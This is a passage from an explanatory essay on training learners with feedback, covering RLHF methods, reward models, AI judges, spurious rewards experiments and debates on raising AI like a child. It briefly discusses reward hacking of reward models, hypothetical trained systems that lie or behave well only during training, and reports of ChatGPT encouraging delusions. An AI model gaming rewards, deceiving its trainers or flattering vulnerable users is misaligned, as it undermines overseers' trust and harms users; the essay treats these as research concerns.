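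The teachers had only ten short "days" and might eventually have changed their approach, but the experiments give good reason to think that most people use praise as a message by default. Punishment seems to work similarly. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

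### Three ways to interpret a button press

Researchers have built several learners that do not treat a person's feedback as ordinary reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's reaction. It keeps an estimate Ĥ(s, a) of the score that the teacher would give to action a in situation s. When a real score h arrives, TAMER corrects the estimate:

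new Ĥ(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + step size × (h − Ĥ(s, a))

TAMER then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding up future scores, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's consequences before judging it, so the learner doesn't need to. This removes the dog's loop, because next to the house TAMER predicts +1 for going in and −1 for entering the garden, so it goes in.

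TAMER learns nothing from silence, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention. It also doesn't need to try actions at random if the teacher knows the task, because each punishment lowers the predicted score for a bad action until another action looks better. When the learner takes several steps a second, people can't react to one step before the next, so Knox and Stone divide each score among the recent steps according to how likely the teacher was to be reacting to each.

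In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) report that trainers practised for about ten minutes and then spent about 15 minutes teaching a program to play Tetris. By its third game, the program cleared an average of more than 50 lines, reaching that level about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned without a teacher. Some of those programs eventually played far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. A TAMER learner learns faster, but it depends on how well its teacher can judge the game.

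Policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treats each press as evidence about whether an action is right. Suppose a teacher labels actions correctly with probability C, and the learner at first considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong. After k approvals and m disapprovals, the evidence has probability C^k × (1 − C)^m if the action is right and (1 − C)^k × C^m if it is wrong. Bayes' rule compares the two, and their common factors cancel. Only the difference Δ = k − m matters:

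P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8 and three more approvals than disapprovals, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the probability is always 0.5. The learner can combine the teacher's feedback with the task's own rewards by multiplying these probabilities by those it has worked out from the rewards. Griffith and colleagues tested the method on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated teachers that made random mistakes.

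Three approvals count as three pieces of evidence only if the teacher's errors are independent, but real teachers often repeat the same mistake. Someone who praises every step onto the path will approve such a step all three times even when it leads away from the house, and the formula will then give this wrong action a 0.985 probability of being right.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH, short for convergent actor-critic by humans. It treats feedback as a judgement of how much better an action was than the learner's usual behaviour. As Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, explain, this quantity is the advantage:

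A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from state s onward. COACH replaces (reward − baseline) in the policy-gradient rule with the teacher's score.

MacGlashan and colleagues developed this method because their experiments showed that people judge a learner against its recent performance. A teacher gives the same behaviour a better score after seeing something worse.

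The table shows what happens when a teacher gives one action three scores of +1. TAMER starts with a prediction of 0 and has a step size of 0.5, policy shaping assumes C is 0.8, and COACH chooses between three equally likely actions with a step size of 1.

| Method | What the number means | After 1 press | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicted score for the action | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
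| Policy shaping | Probability that the action is right | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| COACH | Probability of choosing the action | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

All three methods now favour the action. Suppose the teacher then gets used to the good behaviour and starts giving it only +0.3, much as the dog trainers reduced their praise. After three such scores, TAMER's prediction drops to about 0.37. A worse action that earned +0.5 when the teacher was more generous may now have a higher prediction, and the learner may go back to it. Policy shaping still counts each press as an approval, and COACH still makes the action more likely. Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards and recommended prediction methods that can adapt, but a prediction adapts only for actions the teacher keeps judging.

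COACH doesn't match real teachers perfectly either. The advantage compares an action with the learner's average behaviour, so it always averages to zero over the learner's own choices. Teachers whose feedback followed the advantage would therefore balance praise and blame. Sophie's teachers did not, and the dog trainers kept praising a dog that had walked home perfectly for a week.

### Making judgements go further

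A teacher can't judge every step individually when a learner needs millions of them. One way to reduce the work is to treat a lack of response as a judgement. Chisari and colleagues trained a robot arm that chose a movement 20 times a second, starting from ten demonstrations. Their program labelled every step as good until the teacher pressed a button, then labelled every step as worthless until the next press. When a movement needed only a small correction, the teacher could steer the arm with a gamepad. The robot learned to imitate the good and corrected steps and ignored the rest. Two presses could label hundreds of steps, and 100 attempts took about 20 minutes, though someone still had to watch the robot throughout.

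Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, largely removed the need for a teacher to watch the learner throughout training. Their program showed a person two clips of the learner's behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person chose the better one. Comparisons avoid some problems with scores. A generous teacher and a strict one may score the same two clips very differently but still prefer the same one, and a teacher whose standards rise during training can still say which clip is better.

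To turn comparisons into rewards, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that a person prefers item A to item B with this probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.50; a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. So if people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C just as often, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

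The reward model is the neural network that supplies these scores. During training, the program takes a pair of clips that a person has compared and adjusts the network to reduce −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. If the network scores the preferred clip at 1.0 and the other at 0.5, P is about 0.62, and the adjustment pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, or about 0.38. If the preferred clip already leads by three points, the strength is only about 0.05. The network therefore changes most when the person's choice contradicts its scores.

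Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The learner practised, adjusting its behaviour to maximise predicted reward, the person compared clips from its practice, and the program retrained the reward model on the comparisons so far. To make good use of the person's time, the program trained several reward models and chose pairs of clips for which their predictions differed.

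In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. In less than an hour, one person made about 900 comparisons between clips of one or two seconds, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person therefore saw only about 1 per cent of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the flips it produced were less graceful.

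The formula has limits that more comparisons can't remove. It gives every item one score, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer short answers and the other half long ones, the reward model learns that length doesn't matter, even though it matters to every rater.

### InstructGPT and the penalty for drifting

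OpenAI applied the same method to language models on a large scale with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request, and the reward model learned from the rankings for about 33,000 requests.

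Ranking nine answers settles all 36 comparisons between pairs, but the information in those comparisons overlaps. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log2 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they treated the pairs as unrelated examples, so they kept all the pairs from one ranking together in a single update.

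The contractors often disagreed. Two contractors who supplied training data preferred the same answer about 73 per cent of the time, and two from a separate group not used for training agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time. If a fraction p of raters prefers one answer, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.84, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 84 per cent of the time. The reward model matched the training group's choices about 72 per cent of the time and other raters' choices about 70 per cent of the time.

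In the final stage the model wrote about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored them all without human help. A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those people have compared, and a learner that pursues its scores too far can find answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward used in training = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π0(y))

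Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π0(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so if an answer has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × log 100, or only about 0.09 points. But small changes add up over a long text. If each token in a 200-token answer has become twice as likely, the penalty is about 2.8 points.

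It is possible to work out which policy is best under this reward. Let π*(y) be the starting probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average reward of any policy π, including the penalty, is then:

β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy. In the next table, the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 to answers A, B and C.

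| Policy | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy with β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Best policy with β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a large β the model hardly changes, and with a small one nearly all its answers take the form that the reward model scores highest. An answer that the starting model would never give has zero probability whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore favours good answers that the model could already produce over entirely new ones.

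Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it came from, about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a modest amount of judging had more effect on the model's behaviour than a hundredfold difference in size.

### Replacing the human judge

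InstructGPT's reward model took over the scoring from people but still learned from their choices. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced many of those choices with a language model's. They showed the model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. The model's probabilities for the two replies became the label for that pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels in the usual way. The language model supplied all of the roughly 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, but the researchers still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

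Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human judges. They started with a model that had learned to imitate summaries written by people, then trained one version using human comparisons of summaries and another using an AI model's comparisons. Raters preferred the human-feedback version's summaries to the starting model's 73 per cent of the time, and the AI-feedback version's 71 per cent of the time. AI judges have weaknesses, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

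A general question about which answer is better leaves the grader to decide what matters. A rubric divides the judgement into written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each request its own list of criteria, and an AI grader checked the answer against them. In the simplest version the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

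reward = Σ (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / Σ weight

For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7/10, or 0.7. On a set of medical questions, training with rubrics improved results by up to about 30 per cent over training with an AI grader that gave each answer an overall mark. Experts can write the criteria once, and a program can then apply them any number of times. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, uses more than 48,000 criteria from 262 doctors, and an AI model does the grading.

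Mathematics and programming often need no such criteria. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the model R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program can check, with one reward for a correct result and another for following the required layout. They avoided reward models at this stage because they expected R1-Zero to exploit them. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem, and their average reward served as the baseline. If four of the 16 are right and each right answer earns 1, the baseline is 0.25, so right answers get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25 before the algorithm rescales them. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

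R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent during training. The program checked 512 answers in each of 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million in total. Checking them at one a minute would take a person more than 40 years of full-time work. People had already written the problems and recorded the right answers.

The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle requests whose answers no program can check. Guo and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

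By 2026, having a person react to a learner as it works was one of many training methods. Bahrpeyma lists twelve families of methods for adapting rewards during training, with live human teaching, learning from preferences and guidance from large pretrained models as three separate families. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. The company said Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

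In the published methods, people rarely score the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. They write the problems, principles and rubrics, and they compare sample answers to train or check a grader. A mistake in any of this work can affect millions of rewards before a person reads one of the answers. Companies rarely publish how many human comparisons they still collect, so outsiders can't tell exactly what share of the judging people do.

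## What the learner brings to training: instinct, upbringing and pretraining

Two learners can respond differently to the same rewards, however carefully the teacher turns judgements into rewards. Animal trainers learned this early, because evolution gives animals habits before any training begins. A pretrained language model has also picked up habits, from text, before it receives its first reward.

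### Animals that stopped working for their food

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner, then started a business training animals for tourist attractions, shop displays and television commercials. They trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described a pattern of failures among these animals.

The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box for a display with a piggy bank. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and it made the display unworkable.

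The pigs carried large wooden coins to a bank and usually got food after every four or five. At first they worked fast. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to repeatedly drop the coin on the way, root it along the ground with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The Brelands wondered whether the pigs weren't hungry enough, but hungrier pigs rooted even more.

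The learning rules described so far predict the opposite. Rooting delays the food, so with γ below 1 the direct trip to the bank has the higher value. Each meal that follows a direct trip should also make another direct trip more likely. The Brelands noticed that the intruding movements were the ones each species uses to get food in nature. Pigs root for it, and a raccoon's rubbing can take the shell off a crayfish. They called the effect instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instincts close to the behaviour the trainer wants, the trained behaviour moves towards the instinct over time, even if the animal loses food as a result.

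Instinct sometimes helped the business. The Brelands wanted chickens to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds started scratching at it. The Brelands turned this into a show in which a chicken switched on a "juke box" and danced. A bird could make over 10,000 scratches in a day's work, though it needed none of them to earn its food.

The Brelands concluded that psychologists had wrongly assumed that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any signal about equally well. The first assumption is close to Turing's hope that a child's mind resembles an empty notebook. Their evidence consists of a few cases from a long career, with no control groups and no count of the pigs that kept banking properly. In a task with toy capsules, about a fifth of the chickens drifted,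 dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, while most of the others learned the job. Still, the cases show that a reward can teach a behaviour and then fail to maintain it.

### Taste, illness and shock

Two psychologists soon found a similar limit in the laboratory rat, the animal on which much of the general theory was based. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation when he noticed that his rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their cages. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats connected with the effects of the radiation.

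Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested the idea in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others electric shocks to their feet. Later they presented the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

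What the rats learned depended on the combination of signal and punishment, so a theory that gives each signal and each punishment a single strength can't predict this crossed pattern. If rats noticed tastes more easily, both groups would have avoided the taste more than the other signal. If illness were a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both signals more than the shocked rats did.

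Several journals rejected the paper, and Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. The experiment did lack control groups, which mattered because a rat that has just had a shock may be nervous of any light or noise without having connected it with the shock. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that this does happen, but that the nervousness had gone within five minutes. In 1981 they gave every trained rat a shock and an illness a day apart, with a light or a taste just before only one of them. Several days later, the rats almost stopped drinking if a light had preceded the shock or a taste had preceded the illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

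This bias needs little or no experience after birth. Adult rats could have learned it from experience, since an upset stomach usually follows a meal rather than a flash of light, but Domjan and a colleague got much the same result from one-day-old pups, using the feel of cardboard in place of the light and noise.

Taste is also an exception to the rule that feedback must come quickly, since adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins four to six hours later. But the day-old pups learned only when the injection followed the taste at once, so the preference for certain combinations and the ability to learn despite a delay seem to develop separately.

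The Brelands had shown that trained behaviour can decay into instinct. Garcia and Koelling showed that the learner's nature also affects which connections form in the first place. Both results damaged general-process theory, the belief that the same laws govern all learning, so that a rat pressing a lever can represent all other learning. The limit on which connections form is not absolute, because other researchers have used shocks to teach rats to avoid a taste under different conditions. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that tested all four combinations, which is a small base for such a famous result.

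### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something comparable in language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues used, on mathematics problems, then repeated the training with worse and worse rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the 500 test problems in MATH-500. The table shows how much each reward raised that figure.

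| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

With the coin toss, each answer had an even chance of a reward whatever it contained. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalized the answers that lost the toss, and just as many of those were right. The model's improvement therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being right.

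The same rewards barely improved other model families and sometimes made them worse. OLMo models, for example, improved substantially only when they were rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a tendency that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before they trained it. In 65 per cent of its answers it wrote a short Python program, although it could not run the program and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 per cent of these answers right, against 28.0 per cent of the rest. Under random rewards the share of answers with Python rose to as much as 95.6 per cent. If each kind of answer had kept its old success rate, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59 per cent, which is roughly half of the total gain.

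The habit also worked without any training. When the researchers made the model begin each answer by stating that it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another family, from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent, so encouraging a habit helps only a learner that is good at it.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm may update the model several times on one batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the model wrote the answer, clipping blocks any update that would push it further. If the fraction is 20 per cent, a token that started at 0.10 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12. It can reach either limit, so clipping blocks some rewards and some punishments. A token that started at 0.90 has limits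 of 0.72 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping sometimes blocks a punishment for this token but never a reward. Over many tosses, this gives the model a small push towards whatever it already does most.

When the researchers switched clipping off, their main runs did not reproduce the improvement within 650 steps, though repeated runs were erratic and some improved by chance. The mechanism resembles instinctive drift, because behaviour slides towards an old habit that the reward does not favour. But Qwen's habit happened to work well on the test, while the pigs' habit lost them food.

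### Did the model already know the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler cause. MATH-500 is older than the Qwen models, and its problems and solutions are on the internet, so the model might have seen them in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them from the unfinished text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2 per cent correctly.

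A model probably could not do this without having seen the test. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this pattern on the 2025 papers of the AIME competition, which were written after the models' training data ended. On those papers, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

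The starting score of 49.4 per cent may also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much better on MATH-500 when they left out the standard chat layout around each question. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from the model getting used to the layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu listed *Spurious Rewards* among several papers with this kind of problem, and argued that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a good prompt.

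Others doubted that leakage fully explained the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though that list may be incomplete. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the same paper found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping is too weak to explain them. The paper suggested instead that random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced.

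Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two saved versions of the same seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. One was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, when the developers had begun mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers attached random rewards to the answers, then trained each version on each set. Within a set, both versions received exactly the same answers and rewards. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set.

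| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Nor can the rewards have taught it which answers were right. Mao and colleagues express this as:

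I(R; C | X, H) = 0

Here R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the question and H is the training so far. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Turing worried that a reward carries only one bit, but this reward carries none. The average gains are the reliable figures, because picking the best of 16 runs requires looking at the correct answers.

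With correct rewards, the difference between versions of the model was even larger. An early version, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on the arithmetic problems. The version from the end of pretraining, trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, gained 79.5 points on average. The two versions differed only in how much text they had trained on, since the network's design and size, the kind of problem and the scoring were the same.

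Random rewards were much less dependable. They raised the first mid-training version's score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but four of those runs produced nearly all of the gain. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw nothing similar in the OLMo models they tested.

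In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. A model can hardly learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the instruction must have triggered an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that this ability might be shallow, such as writing out answers more reliably.

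Leakage probably explains a good part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it can't explain gains on problems newly generated by a program. *Checking the Checkers* calls the mechanism an open question. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* says that gains from random rewards can arise without any genuine improvement in ability, and recommends that researchers include such rewards as a control. If a new training method beats the untrained model but not training with random rewards, the comparison doesn't show that the model learned anything from the method's reward.

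### Raising a machine like a child

Some researchers have proposed bringing up an artificial intelligence much as parents bring up a child. In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) argue for this as a way to build skill. They distinguish a system's potential intelligence, the most it could reach in its lifetime, from its realised intelligence, what it can do now. A human baby has high potential intelligence but very little realised intelligence. A good tutor helps the learner realise its potential sooner, so a well-tutored system may need less potential to reach a given level.

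Bieger and colleagues describe nine ways to tutor, including giving the learner easier versions of a task, having it practice the situations that cause trouble, demonstrating the task, and guiding its movements as a tennis coach moves a pupil's arm. They tried simple forms of seven of these on a Q-learner that had to cross a grid or solve a small sliding puzzle, and it needed fewer steps to master the tasks. They present these trials as illustrations, not as an experiment.

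Their own account shows how much a pupil needs before tutoring can work. A learner can use a demonstration only if it can match somebody else's movements to its own, and an explanation only if it has language, memory and something to connect the new knowledge to. Children are born inclined to imitate, but the researchers had to build a special pair of Q-learners to make imitation work. The tasks tested only skill, so they don't show whether a tutored machine would come to share its tutor's values.

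That further claim was the subject of *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, an online debate from the time of the AGI-12 conference in 2012. Supporters hoped to give a system human values through everyday contact while its abilities were still limited. A critic named Stuart replied that a teacher would have to distinguish between four systems that might all look equally well brought up: one that has become friendly, one that has learned to lie, one that behaves well only until it leaves the training environment, and one that has a mistaken idea of what counts as a human being or as suffering.

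Ben, a developer of a system called OpenCog, answered that his confidence came from knowing its design, not from any likeness to a child. OpenCog stores its goals openly, along with estimates of how likely each action is to serve them. Developers could read these while the system was young and simple, and watch for signs of trouble as it grew. Being able to inspect goals this way is a better basis for gradual trust than good behaviour alone. But Ben conceded that he had no proof and that a mature system might be hard to read. Another participant objected that a system that works well today may act quite differently in untested circumstances. A language model's network, by contrast, has no labelled list of goals to inspect.

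Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the comparison with children in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a baby's brain is not a blank canvas, even though it lacks many adult behaviours, because the way a child responds to kindness, scolding or neglect is itself part of human nature. They cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because people are not that malleable. In their view, a machine with a different design and origin would not react to a kindergarten or a Soviet training programme as a human would.

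Reinforcement learning gives a more exact version of this argument. Parents smile, frown or send a child to bed, and the child's own brain turns these events into something like reward or punishment. A frown works partly because the child already minds what other people think. If the brain's inborn reward function produces compassion in this way, developers who copied only what parents do would leave out that reward function. They can't just copy the inborn rewards either, because neuroscientists disagree about how far the brain learns by reinforcement, and nobody has yet worked out which inborn rewards lead to compassion.

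One participant in the 2012 debate pointed to sociopaths, who don't reliably take up the values they are taught even though their brains are almost entirely like other people's. If such a small difference can make an ordinary upbringing fail, the much larger difference between a machine and a human brain might well do so too. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that only human brains can learn values from an upbringing. When somebody asked how narrow the range of suitable minds was, nobody could give more than a guess.

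Supporters of upbringing now have a new reply, based on language models. A pretrained model is not a blank slate, because its training text is full of people comforting, blaming, forgiving and keeping promises to one another. The teacher may only have to select among patterns of human behaviour that the model can already produce. Anthropic's work with written principles offers some support, since its language model could judge harmlessness in place of people. That makes Stuart's fourth pupil, the one with mistaken ideas, less of a worry, at least in familiar cases. The experiments with random rewards support the reply more generally, as they show how much of a model's ability can come from pretraining. But they measured arithmetic and similar skills, which are not evidence of kindness.

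Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the reply and answer that an AI which imitates a drunk does not become drunk. They also mention reports of ChatGPT encouraging mentally unwell people in their delusions, which a kind person would not do. ChatGPT had been through both pretraining and a great deal of feedback, so it is hard to tell which was at fault. Human text also contains plenty of cruelty, and to predict it well, a model must continue a cruel passage as readily as a kind one.

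An actor playing a drunk can stagger convincingly all evening, but he will run straight for the door if the theatre catches fire. This suggests that, to find out whether a model's kindness is more than a performance, researchers would have to watch it in situations where kindness no longer resembles the text it learned from and no longer earns a reward.

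## Which tasks feedback can teach

Feedback can teach a task if the learner sometimes succeeds at it and the teacher can tell success from failure. A reward can strengthen only what the learner actually does, so an apprentice cook whose soufflés never rise earns no approval to learn from, even if the chef is a good judge of soufflés. A chef who has lost the sense of taste may approve good and bad sauces alike, and that approval doesn't help the apprentice make better ones.

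### When every attempt fails

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a program gives each one 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, each attempt then changes the model in proportion to its advantage:

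advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of the eight attempts passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each fail gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Let p be the probability that a single attempt passes. All eight pass with probability p^8 and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8, so the chance that a group teaches anything is:

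1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate p | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

At a success rate of 0.001, the model needs about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful lesson. Larger groups don't reduce the work, because a group of 64 attempts contains a success about 6 per cent of the time but takes eight times as much work. If the model never succeeds, it gets no useful lessons however many attempts it makes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, states this as a limit on the whole family of algorithms. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), for example, models with three billion parameters failed at formal problems about cause and effect both before and after training, while models with seven billion or more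 usually improved.

GRPO cannot learn from a group of attempts that all failed, because it compares the attempts with one another. A model can still learn from such a group if every wrong answer is given −1. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, using only problems on which all eight attempts had failed. After training, the model could solve more problems within 256 attempts on two difficult test sets. This fits the earlier experiments with punishment, in which a model that had good alternatives to its wrong answers moved towards those alternatives.

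The table also shows why developers use a curriculum, which takes the learner from easier problems to harder ones. A problem is most useful when the learner solves it about half the time. Practice raises the success rate p, so a problem that was too hard becomes useful and eventually too easy to teach anything. Developers then have to find harder ones. Skinner's trainer did much the same when he required a little more of the pigeon after each step it mastered.

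Cai and colleagues built a curriculum that measures how difficult each problem is for the particular model. They let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and recorded when it first succeeded. They then picked 20 problems near the limit of its ability, ten that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved at all. They trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to all 20, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. GRPO without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain came from the imitation, which gave the models successful solutions to build on.

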